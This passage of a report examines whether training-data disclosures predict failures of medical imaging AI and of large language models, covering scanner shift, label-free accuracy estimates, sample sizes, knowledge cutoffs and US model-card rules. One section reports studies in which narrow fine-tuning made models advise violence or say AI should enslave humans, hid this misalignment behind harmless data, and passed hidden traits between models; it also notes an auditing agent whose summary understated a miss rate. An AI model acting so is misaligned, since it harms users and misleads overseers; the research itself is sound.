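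The predicted size of the change was also unreliable in mammography. For one machine, the Senograph 2000D, the predicted change in AUC was off by 0.031 on average, hardly better than the 0.033 to 0.040 for the simple changes. The generator was also trained on images from every scanner it imitated. It could not have imitated a scanner without such images, so a vendor needs images from the deployer's machine to run this test.

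Simple image changes are still attractive because they are cheap and need no generator. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) introduces ModelAuditor, an AI agent that asks where a hospital will use a model and picks image changes to match. An audit takes less than ten minutes and costs under $0.50. For a melanoma classifier intended for use with smartphone cameras in rural clinics, the agent tried changes in lighting and zoom. Modest changes in brightness lowered sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, and the classifier's AUC was indeed much lower on a collection of less standardised photographs.

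The agent's written summary was less reliable than its measurements. The agent warned that the model would miss every third melanoma, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half. Stammel and colleagues found that simple changes often made a scanner shift look less harmful than it was, so a good result from such an audit is only weak reassurance, though a bad one is still a good reason to investigate.

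### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Once a hospital has run a product on its own images, it can use the model's confidence to estimate how accurate the model is on them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for this called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the vendor's test images. The vendor finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed, say 0.70. If only 78% of the hospital's images exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy there is 78%.

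In tests on photographs and text, this method was usually two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It did worse when a familiar category contained unfamiliar members, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. In four such datasets, the average error was 7 to 18 percentage points, compared with 4 to 10 when the members were familiar. A hospital that uses a model trained on adults on children may face the same problem.

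No improvement to the method can solve this in general. Garg and colleagues proved that accuracy on new data can be determined without labels only if one makes assumptions about what has changed. An invented example shows why. A model flags every X-ray with a pale patch. The vendor tests it on 1,000 patients and it flags 200. At the hospital, it flags 350 out of 1,000, and there are at least two possible reasons:

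| | Patients with disease | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test | 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 92% |
| Hospital, if more patients are ill | 400 | 320 | 30 | 80 | 89% |
| Hospital, if its scanner adds pale patches | 200 | 160 | 190 | 40 | 77% |

If the images look the same in both cases, the model's scores will too, and any method that uses only images and scores must give the same estimate. The hospital needs other information to choose between 89% and 77%. A vendor's equipment list could supply some of it by showing that the hospital's scanner was missing from the training data.

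Most such methods assume that images of a given kind are as likely to show disease as before, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). The scanner in the example breaks this assumption, because a pale patch in its images is much less likely to mean disease.

Accuracy is also often the wrong measure to estimate, because a model that flags nobody is highly accurate when a disease is rare. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts a model's confidence separately for each diagnosis, to estimate other measures too. In its classification tests, the average error was 3 percentage points for accuracy, 8 for AUC, 16 for sensitivity and 24 for positive predictive value. Two of the three tasks used everyday photographs, one of them with 100 categories, so the estimates might be better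 on a simpler medical task. Still, an average error of 16 points is too large for a hospital that needs to know whether sensitivity is 90% or 75%.

These researchers designed the method for changes in image acquisition. It assumes that the hospital's patients are similar to those in the vendor's data and are labelled by the same rules, and it works best when the disease is about equally common in both groups. They recommend checking labelled cases if the estimate falls below what the hospital would accept, if different confidence measures disagree, or if the estimated disease frequency is far from the vendor's.

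It may be easier to rank models than to estimate how well each one works. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray foundation models at new hospitals without using diagnoses from those hospitals. In the best case, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, meaning only two adjacent models were in the wrong order. A hospital could use such a ranking to decide which model to test properly, though the best of the six may still not be good enough.

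### Measuring the distance between datasets

Another approach is to measure how much the hospital's images differ from the training images. Ahmed, Lu and Kalpathy-Cramer, in *Distance Metrics Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance of AI Oncology Models for Clinical Deployment*, tried this on 108,230 mammograms from four devices. They trained breast density models on one device at a time and used each network's internal features to represent every image as a point in space. They then calculated the transport distance between devices, the least movement needed to turn one device's cloud of points into another's.

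The model did worse as distance from the training device increased, with an average correlation of −0.977. Average thresholded confidence predicted performance almost as well, with a correlation of 0.962 between estimated and true performance. The researchers propose plotting distance against performance for known devices, then reading off the expected performance for a new one.

These correlations are far stronger than the −0.30 that Shen and colleagues found between intensive-care units, and Aubreville's distance measure failed to reflect the performance drops between pathology scanners. One reason may be that the mammography study involved a single task and four devices, so each correlation rests on only a few points. It is unclear whether a fifth device would fall on the same line. The vendor also needs labelled images from several devices to fit the line.

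A distance also doesn't indicate whether performance will rise or fall. In the chest X-ray experiment by Stammel and colleagues, moving to another make of scanner sometimes improved performance. A hospital that knew only the distance between the two makes would have expected performance to drop.

#### Alarms that do not mean harm

Software that monitors a hospital's images for changes has the same difficulty. Some changes in a network's internal features are certain to be harmless because they cancel out before they reach its scores, as in the earlier example of men and women with the same pneumonia score. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) made six such changes to two chest X-ray models. A monitor that tracked the features raised an alarm every time, while one that tracked the scores never did.

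They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the score monitor in 52%. Changes in the scores better predicted how much calibration (the accuracy of the predicted probabilities) would suffer, while changes in the features better predicted a loss of AUC, which measures ranking. The best monitor therefore depends on whether the hospital is more worried about calibration or ranking. Both models had mediocre AUCs on the original images (0.73 and 0.71), and the changes were artificial, so the alarm rates may differ in practice.

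A hospital's data can also change without visibly affecting a model's performance. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that performance was a poor guide to whether the data had changed. Whether a monitor detected the change depended heavily on the number of images.

### Using disagreement to detect failure

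A better alarm would sound only when the model is getting worse. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a system that looks for cases on which plausible versions of a model disagree. D3M learns a range of possible weights for the network's last layer. It draws many versions from that range, compares their answers with the main model's on familiar data, and records the largest disagreement. It repeats this on many samples to find out how much disagreement is normal. At the hospital, it raises an alarm if disagreement on new cases is higher than on about 90% of the familiar samples.

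This makes underspecification a warning sign. Similarly, the five copies of De Fauw and colleagues' retinal system produced conflicting maps of unfamiliar scans. The table shows how often D3M detected a known loss of performance, with a false alarm rate below 10%.

| New data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A new collection of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
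| Tumour tissue from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Detection on the heart records was worse with 20 cases than with 10, but this is probably noise, since results varied widely between runs. D3M rarely raised an alarm on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where a model that predicts death within 14 days had hardly got worse. D3M did raise an alarm when the researchers trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and used it on older patients.

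Disagreement can reveal a failure only if the training data allowed different answers. If the data strongly favour a shortcut, all the versions of the model may use it and agree on the same wrong answers. An alarm doesn't show how much performance has fallen, or for whom. At a false alarm rate of 10%, a weekly check would produce about five false alarms a year even if nothing had changed. D3M also requires the vendor to train the model in a particular way, so a hospital can't simply add it to a product it has bought.

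Unlabelled images are more useful for correcting a threshold than for measuring performance. Roschewitz and colleagues found that about 250 screening cases without diagnoses were enough to realign a mammography model's scores on a new scanner. Their correction assumes that the scores moved because the images changed. In the example of the pale patches, the correction would help if the scanner were the cause, but if more patients were ill, it would raise the threshold and the model would miss some of them.

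### How many confirmed cases a hospital needs

Local validation is a test of the model on the deployer's own data, before or during use. It requires the fewest assumptions, but to measure sensitivity a hospital needs enough patients who have the disease. For a sensitivity of *p* and a margin of error of *d*, the number needed for a 95% confidence interval is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

To measure a sensitivity of about 0.90 to within 0.05, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 patients with the disease. In a screening programme where 0.8% of women have cancer, it would need to test about 17,000 women to find that many.

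| Margin of error | Cancers needed | Women screened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 35 | About 4,400 |
| 0.05 | 139 | About 17,400 |
| 0.02 | 865 | About 108,000 |

The number of exams needed depends greatly on the task. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia prevalence of 34.2%, about 400 X-rays would contain 139 cases. Specificity is much easier to measure in screening, because nearly everyone is healthy. About 1,800 healthy women are enough to measure a specificity of 0.95 to within 0.01.

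A service that screens 500 women a week would take about eight months to see 17,400. Even then, it would not know about all the cancers that both the model and the radiologists had missed, which may not be found for years. The service can save time by running the model on stored images from women whose outcomes it already knows, but only if those images come from the machines and software it uses now.

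A change in the recall rate shows up much sooner. If the service normally recalls 5% of women, it expects 25 recalls a week, and the number will usually vary by chance between about 15 and 35. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 50 recalls in the first week. Even a rise from 5% to 6% would probably be detectable after about 1,900 women, or four weeks. The London team could therefore recalibrate its mammography system within weeks, though only confirmed diagnoses could show whether the system was recalling the right women.

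### Whether small hospitals can afford to keep testing

A single local validation covers one version of the model, on one set of machines, at one time. A software update or retraining can make the results out of date, so there is good reason to repeat the test, but many products come without any plan to do so. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the American regulator, include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

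Small hospitals may not be able to afford a test this large, and it would also take them a long time. A service that screens 100 women a week would need more than three years to see 17,400. In Mackenzie and colleagues' audit, some versions of the mammography software were in use for only one or two years, so the service might never finish testing one version before the next arrived. Requiring every hospital to measure sensitivity this precisely would in effect keep small hospitals from using the products, or push them into tests too small to be very informative.

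Hospitals could share the work instead. Ten services of that size would together screen 17,400 women in about four months. If they used the same machine model, software version and settings, one shared estimate might serve them all. But that average could hide one service with unusual patients or a different radiation dose, so each service would still need to monitor its own recall rate. This requires no confirmed diagnoses and works even with small numbers, though more slowly.

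Sharing seems a better answer than exempting small hospitals. Their patients face the same risk from a bad model, and a small hospital would take longer to notice the harm.

### Choosing what to test first

A hospital can't measure sensitivity precisely for every machine and patient group, because each one needs its own 139 cases. Training provenance can help it choose which ones to test. Suppose a hospital can afford to run the model on 100 past cancers, and a tenth of its images come from a make of machine missing from the vendor's list. A random sample would include about 10 cancers from that make, so a sensitivity of 0.90 would have a margin of error of about 0.19. If the hospital instead chose 70 of the 100 cancers from that make, the margin would be about 0.07.

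The other 30 should come from machines on the list, since a listed make can also cause problems, as the newer Hologic model did in Kelly and colleagues' study. With 30 cancers, the margin is about 0.11, which is small enough to detect a serious failure but not a moderate one.

The same reasoning applies to patients, so a hospital that treats children should test an adult-trained product on the youngest children first. If the vendor's data sheet gives positive cases by group, the hospital can also look for groups with many images but few positive cases, which each group's share of the training data would not show.

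A deployer can also use provenance to decide what to test first after an alarm. If recalls rise on one machine in the week of a software update, and the vendor had no images from the new version, the hospital should test that machine before looking for a change in its patients.

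## Whether training data disclosures predict failures of general-purpose models

The vendor of a mammography product could list every site that supplied an image, and both vendor and hospital know what the model is for. By contrast, a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is trained mostly on data from the web, with no list of sites and no single label to count at each one. The deployer also chooses the task, which the developer may never have tested. A bank might use the same model to summarise complaints, write code and answer questions about tax.

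Training also happens in several stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen examples and scored answers so that it follows instructions and behaves as intended. The deployer or another company may then fine-tune the model, or train it again on a smaller dataset for a particular use. A description of the pretraining text leaves out these later stages, which can change how the model behaves on every task.

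For these reasons, the numbers from imaging don't apply to general-purpose models. Researchers can still use the same method of counting what the training data contain and checking whether the counts predict errors.

### How often a fact appears

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, whose training data is public, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000.

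Questions about rare facts do not appear to be inherently harder. On another set of questions, people who were given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also tested for cause and effect by training one model on a public web collection and another on the same collection without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, because even the first model could rarely answer those.

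The count must be of documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. Among questions with fewer than five such documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of the two did not predict accuracy. So the number of pages that mention Dante is not enough to judge whether a model has learned where he was born.

BLOOM is now old, but newer models show a similar pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 according to whether it was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 of the models, this formula fitted the scores best:

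quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.58 for climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 for preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on the first topic and 0.43 on the second.

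Model size alone accounted for 42% of the variation in scores, and the topic's frequency for another 18%. A deployer who knows only what is in the training data therefore lacks the stronger predictor. Neither factor explained the remaining 40%, and models of the same size with different training differed by up to 0.23. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data and counted works in a public index instead, so the 18% may understate frequency's importance.

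#### Estimating frequency without the vendor's data

A deployer could make the same kind of estimate when a vendor discloses nothing. Kandpal and colleagues compared five public text collections and found that a fact common in one was usually common in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts about Arab culture and found that the models shared gaps but differed in which facts they got right. A deployer who sees one model fail on a subject has good reason to test another model on it before buying.

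But such estimates don't work for every model. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026), the correlation between the number of Google hits for an area of linguistics and a model's accuracy in that area was 0.715 for GPT-4o but only 0.045 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Even when training data is open, how often a name or fact appears in it can fail to predict errors. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and measured how much worse OLMo-3-7B-Think answered questions about them. The drop was no larger for documents whose names were common in the model's training data (r = −0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero). However, the study tested reasoning about a supplied text, and it used the average frequency of single names, which Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest is a poor measure.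 *LMEnt* (2025), which traced facts through pretraining, also found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets.

Many deployers now connect their models to a search engine or their own documents, which makes pretraining matter less. When Kandpal and colleagues added three Wikipedia paragraphs to each question, accuracy improved most for rare facts. But a model may still answer from memory when the supplied text contradicts it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models and found that post-training changed the balance between memory and supplied text differently across model families. A deployer therefore can't tell from a description of the pretraining data whether supplying the right document will correct an error.

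### A language's share of the data

Developers sometimes disclose what share of the training text is in each language, and in controlled experiments these shares can predict performance. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on different mixtures of languages and fitted a formula to the results. On mixtures left out of the fitting, the formula accounted for at least 99% of the variation in performance in Chinese, Spanish and Japanese. Grouping languages into families was too coarse because it hid effects such as a shared script or vocabulary. A data sheet that reports only "European languages" or "Asian languages" would lose this information.

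A language's share of the training data can be misleading when comparing models trained on different amounts of text. A model with 1% Dutch in 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) was trained on twice as much Dutch as one with 5% in 1 trillion. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages. Adding English reduced the other languages' share of the data but not their amount of text, and performance in those languages hardly dropped, even with English at 60% of the data. The vendor therefore needs to report the total amount of text as well as the percentages.

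Later training also weakens the link between pretraining data and performance. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) trained very small models on mixtures of English, Dutch and Chinese. Before fine-tuning, a language's share of the mixture accounted for about half of the variation in performance in that language. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 37% in English and Dutch and 14% in Chinese. Commercial models go through far more post-training, so language shares are probably a rougher guide to their performance than the controlled experiments suggest.

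### Removing a visual style

CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, offers the closest parallel to a scanner missing from a vendor's list. Early CLIP models recognised objects in sketches and paintings far better than older networks trained on photographs, and researchers disagreed about why. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that CLIP models and ordinary classifiers were about equally robust when trained on the same images, so learning from captions did not explain the difference.

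Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tested whether CLIP did well on drawings because it had trained on drawings. They built a classifier to separate natural images from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, in a collection of 200 million web images. They trained one model on 57 million natural images and another on 57 million images chosen at random from the whole collection.

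| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions, such as drawings, in its training data, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on them but did slightly better on natural images, so a test on photographs would not have revealed the problem. The gap was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so collecting more photographs does not make up for a lack of drawings.

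Only about 8% to 14% of the random web images were clearly renditions, yet the model trained on them did almost as well as one trained on 23% renditions. The useful disclosure here is whether a style is present in reasonable numbers. Without any mention of filtering, "images from the web" would describe all three rows of the table.

### Stated and measured knowledge cutoffs

The most common disclosure about a language model's data is its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data supposedly end. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's knowledge is current up to that date, as a deployer might assume. The study collected monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023, measured which month's versions each model predicted best, and called that month the model's effective cutoff.

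The RedPajama model's training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best fitted versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from older versions, because recent scrapes of the web contain many old copies of Wikipedia pages. The software that removes duplicates missed these copies, often because they differed slightly. Another developer excluded Wikipedia's website from its data, but its model still learned from Wikipedia articles copied to other sites. Both disclosures were accurate, but a deployer relying on them would have misjudged how current the first model's knowledge of Wikipedia was and whether the second model had learned from Wikipedia at all.

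These were early open models, but *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that OLMo-2, a later one, also often gave outdated answers about recurring facts. For commercial models, researchers have to rely on dated questions. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in answer quality, scored from 0 to 2. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a stated cutoff in mid-2024, but its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. Claude Sonnet 4's final drop, in December 2024, matched its stated cutoff of January 2025, but its score had already fallen from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023.

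Some of this may reflect post-training. A model that has learned to decline questions about recent events will score badly on them even if it could answer them correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4's refusals rose from 29% to 47% at the earlier drop. Either way, the deployer does not get a correct answer.

Stated cutoffs for current models are closer to measured ones. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted by the month each fact became public. They fitted a curve to each model's accuracy and recorded the month when accuracy fell to its later, low level.

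| Model | Stated cutoff | Accuracy reaches its low level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 |

A single cutoff date still leaves out much of what a deployer needs to know. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to decline in October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff, and reached its low point at different times for different subjects, from March 2026 for market movements to August for economic policy. Claude Haiku 4.5's stated cutoff was accurate, but the model knew few of the tested facts even from the period before it. In the month before its accuracy dropped, it answered only 37% of questions correctly, when guessing would have scored 25%. Anthropic also disclosed that the model's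 full training data ran to July 2025, five months after the cutoff for reliable knowledge, and a deployer needs both dates.

Training data from after the stated cutoff can also distort tests of trading strategies. Investors run these tests by asking a model to make decisions as of a past date, and the results look too good if the model was trained on data about what happened next. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated cutoff would have been a poor guide for choosing a test period that avoids this problem.

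The measured dates predicted a fall in recall. GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 87% of company earnings published before its recall began to decline and 31% of those published after the decline ended. But when the researchers gave models the financial data available at the time and asked for a forecast, the models' errors did not rise significantly more than those of an older model used for comparison. A cutoff therefore predicts which facts a model will lack better than it predicts how well the model will reason about new ones.

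### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Facts missing from the training data mostly cause errors about those facts, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects that the fine-tuning data never mention. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They asked the model eight ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as advising violence or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The rate for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

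A data sheet would probably describe the insecure-code dataset as 6,000 Python examples. That description would also fit the researchers' secure-code dataset, which did not have this effect. A security scan of the code would not have been enough to predict the effect either, because the same code did not produce similar behaviour when the user in each example explicitly asked for insecure code, say for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

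*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found broad misalignment after fine-tuning on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, so the effect is not limited to code. Subtly wrong advice, which a reviewer would be more likely to miss, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

#### Which models are affected

Training on the same data does not misalign every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, since training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four large models it tested.

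Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning to write insecure code, and that stopping earlier often avoided it. But in Betley and colleagues' experiments on an open coding model, performance on the coding task kept improving after misalignment had begun to rise, so stopping early would have left the model worse at that task. Two vendors could therefore fine-tune the same model on the same data and get different results because one trained for longer.

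Adding harmless data to a fine-tuning set can make misalignment harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned on the standard questions, whatever the mixture. But it gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding, and it gave more of them as the share of insecure code increased. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern. A disclosure would help here, because a deployer could use a description of the fine-tuning data to choose which contexts to test.

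### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Fine-tuning data can also change a model's behaviour when a reader would find nothing wrong with the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes showed a preference for cats too. They called this subliminal learning and found it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a small open model.

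Later work confirms the effect but shows that it is uneven. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a much larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma, and essentially none in Ministral. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new fine-tuning tasks and presents a method that can detect and prevent it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two studies in which it seemed brittle. The title of the LoRA paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. If that is right, the training method matters as much as the data, but this is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

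A student model can pick up a teacher's hidden preference without training on the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own outputs, which another model scored, and the student still acquired the scoring model's hidden preference. They detected no transfer when the scoring model had the same preference but came from a different base model.

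The source of the data is therefore more informative here than their content. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found that the signal was weaker between different models. If a vendor names the model that wrote or scored its training examples, a deployer can at least see whether that model shares a base with the product. But the name is not enough to predict which traits will transfer. The study predicted transfer (rank correlation 0.75) by adding a trait's pattern of internal activity to a model and measuring how strongly the trait appeared, which requires access to the model itself.

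### What could replace a table of sites and diagnoses

In imaging, a deployer can use the number of positive and negative cases at each site to calculate how much a shortcut would help a model predict the labels in that data. For a general-purpose model, the nearest equivalent would be a table counting the training data by combination of source, language, topic, date and quality label. This is a proposal, and none of the studies discussed here has tested whether publishing such a table for a large language model would let deployers predict its failures.

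In an invented example, two vendors each report 1,000 billion tokens, of which 20 billion are in Swahili and 50 billion are about medicine. A clinic in Tanzania wants a model to answer medical questions in Swahili, but these separate totals don't show how much of the Swahili text is about medicine.

| Billions of tokens | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili, medical | 2 | 0.1 |
| Swahili, other topics | 18 | 19.9 |
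| Other languages, medical | 48 | 49.9 |
| Other languages, other topics | 932 | 930.1 |

Vendor A's model has seen 20 times as much medical text in Swahili, which the clinic could not know from the totals. The table would not prove that vendor A's model handles such text better, since a model can use in one language what it learned in another. But it would give the clinic a reason to test vendor B's model more thoroughly on medical terms.

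The closest experimental test involves images. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled which kinds of object appeared in which visual style in CLIP's training data, then tested the models on sketches of certain objects.

| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
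| Photographs and several other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects in the test's list of answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects not in the list | 36.9% |
| Several styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Adding sketches of some objects made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of others. The researchers suggest that it learned a shortcut, treating any sketch as one of the objects it had seen sketched. The pneumonia models used a similar shortcut when they predicted the diagnosis from the hospital. A vendor that disclosed only "includes sketches" could be describing the training data of a model that scored anywhere from 28.1% to 44.3%. However, the sketches of unlisted objects came from a different collection, so the choice of objects may not explain all of the improvement.

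Compiling such a table is feasible but laborious. Kandpal and colleagues took about three weeks on one large computer to identify the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text. Categories can also be hard to assign. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues required their classifiers to be 98% precise, 64% of the web images fitted neither "natural" nor "rendition". A published table would need to include a row for uncertain cases and the table's error rates.

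Fine-tuning data would need different columns, such as who or what wrote each answer and under what instructions. Betley and colleagues also told a model to be evil and misaligned, had it generate number sequences, deleted that instruction from the data, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the result. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, especially when questions were formatted like the training data. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a record of the deleted instruction would have been a much clearer warning. That record would not help if the model that wrote the data had a bad trait its own developer didn't know about.

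### Whether gaps in knowledge are easier to predict than changes in disposition

These results suggest that the content of a model's training data predicts gaps in its knowledge fairly well but is a poor predictor of changes in how it tends to behave. There are exceptions in both cases.

How often a fact appeared in the training data left much of the variation in recall unexplained, and for some models it did not predict recall at all. The content of the data does predict something about disposition, since insecure code and wrong advice raised the risk of misalignment in several independent experiments, while secure code did not. Comparisons between recall and misalignment are uneven because studies of knowledge average over many facts, while the standard test of misalignment has only eight questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment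 changes substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers. Some of the apparent unpredictability may therefore come from how misalignment is measured.

A better reason for the distinction is where the failures appear. If a model was trained on little Swahili medical text, the clinic knows to test it on Swahili medical questions. Betley and colleagues' model gave dangerous answers about marriage, among other subjects, but someone who read a list of its coding tasks would have had no reason to test its marriage advice. It is still an open question why such narrow data have such broad effects.

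Cleaner pretraining data do not seem to prevent narrow fine-tuning from making a model broadly misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment by Tice and colleagues with four versions of the pretraining data. Models from all four became broadly misaligned after such fine-tuning, including those that had been the least misaligned beforehand.

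Measurements of the model itself are more promising. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. A vendor could make such measurements before releasing a fine-tuned version. A deployer who can only send questions to the model has to test its behaviour directly, including in contexts that resemble the fine-tuning data, and repeat the test whenever someone fine-tunes it again.

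## What disclosure rules require, compared with what predicts failure

Few rules on disclosing training data are meant to help deployers. Some help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work, and others help regulators judge a product before it goes on sale. A document can serve either purpose well and still omit the counts, software versions and test results that a deployer such as a hospital needs.

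### The American model card for hospital software

The closest thing hospitals have to a data sheet is HTI-1, a regulation from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US federal health department. It covers predictive tools, such as a sepsis alert, that a developer supplies as part of certified health record software, but not a mammography product that a hospital buys separately.

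Certified software supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* requires disclosure about the algorithms in that software so that clinical users can assess their fairness, appropriateness, validity, effectiveness and safety. Since users are meant to judge whether a tool works, it is fair to ask how well the disclosure could predict failure.

Since January 2025, developers have had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each tool, together known as a model card. Under the regulation in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), these include the criteria for including or excluding training data, how well the data represent demographic groups, and how relevant the data are to the setting where hospitals will use the tool. The regulation does not require the number of cases at each site, disease frequency, labelling rules, software versions or the data used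 to set a threshold.

Shen and colleagues' results from intensive-care units suggest that the demographic item is a weak guide to failure on unfamiliar data. The item on relevance could be more useful, but the developer writes it in its own words. "Trained on adult inpatients at American hospitals" would be an acceptable answer whether or not the model transfers well.

HTI-1 also requires test results, which is its main advantage over a description of the data, but a developer may mark 11 of the 31 items "not available". These include every item on external testing, the tool's validity and fairness on local data, and the schedule for updates. The developer must report validity on data from the same source as the training data, but a shortcut can inflate that figure. The rule doesn't specify a measure, so an AUC alone might satisfy it, and a hospital could not tell from an AUC whether the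 threshold works.

An entry of "not available" is still useful to a buyer. A hospital that sees it beside "external validity" knows it would be relying on internal results alone, and can ask for an external test before buying.

### Why ONC removed the model card

In late December 2025, ONC proposed a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The rule would remove both the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). ONC's main reason was that it had "no publicly available evidence" of benefits to patient care (quoted in Healthcare Dive, 2025). ONC said it had looked for benefits such as the removal of deficient or untested algorithms and the testing of algorithms on local data.

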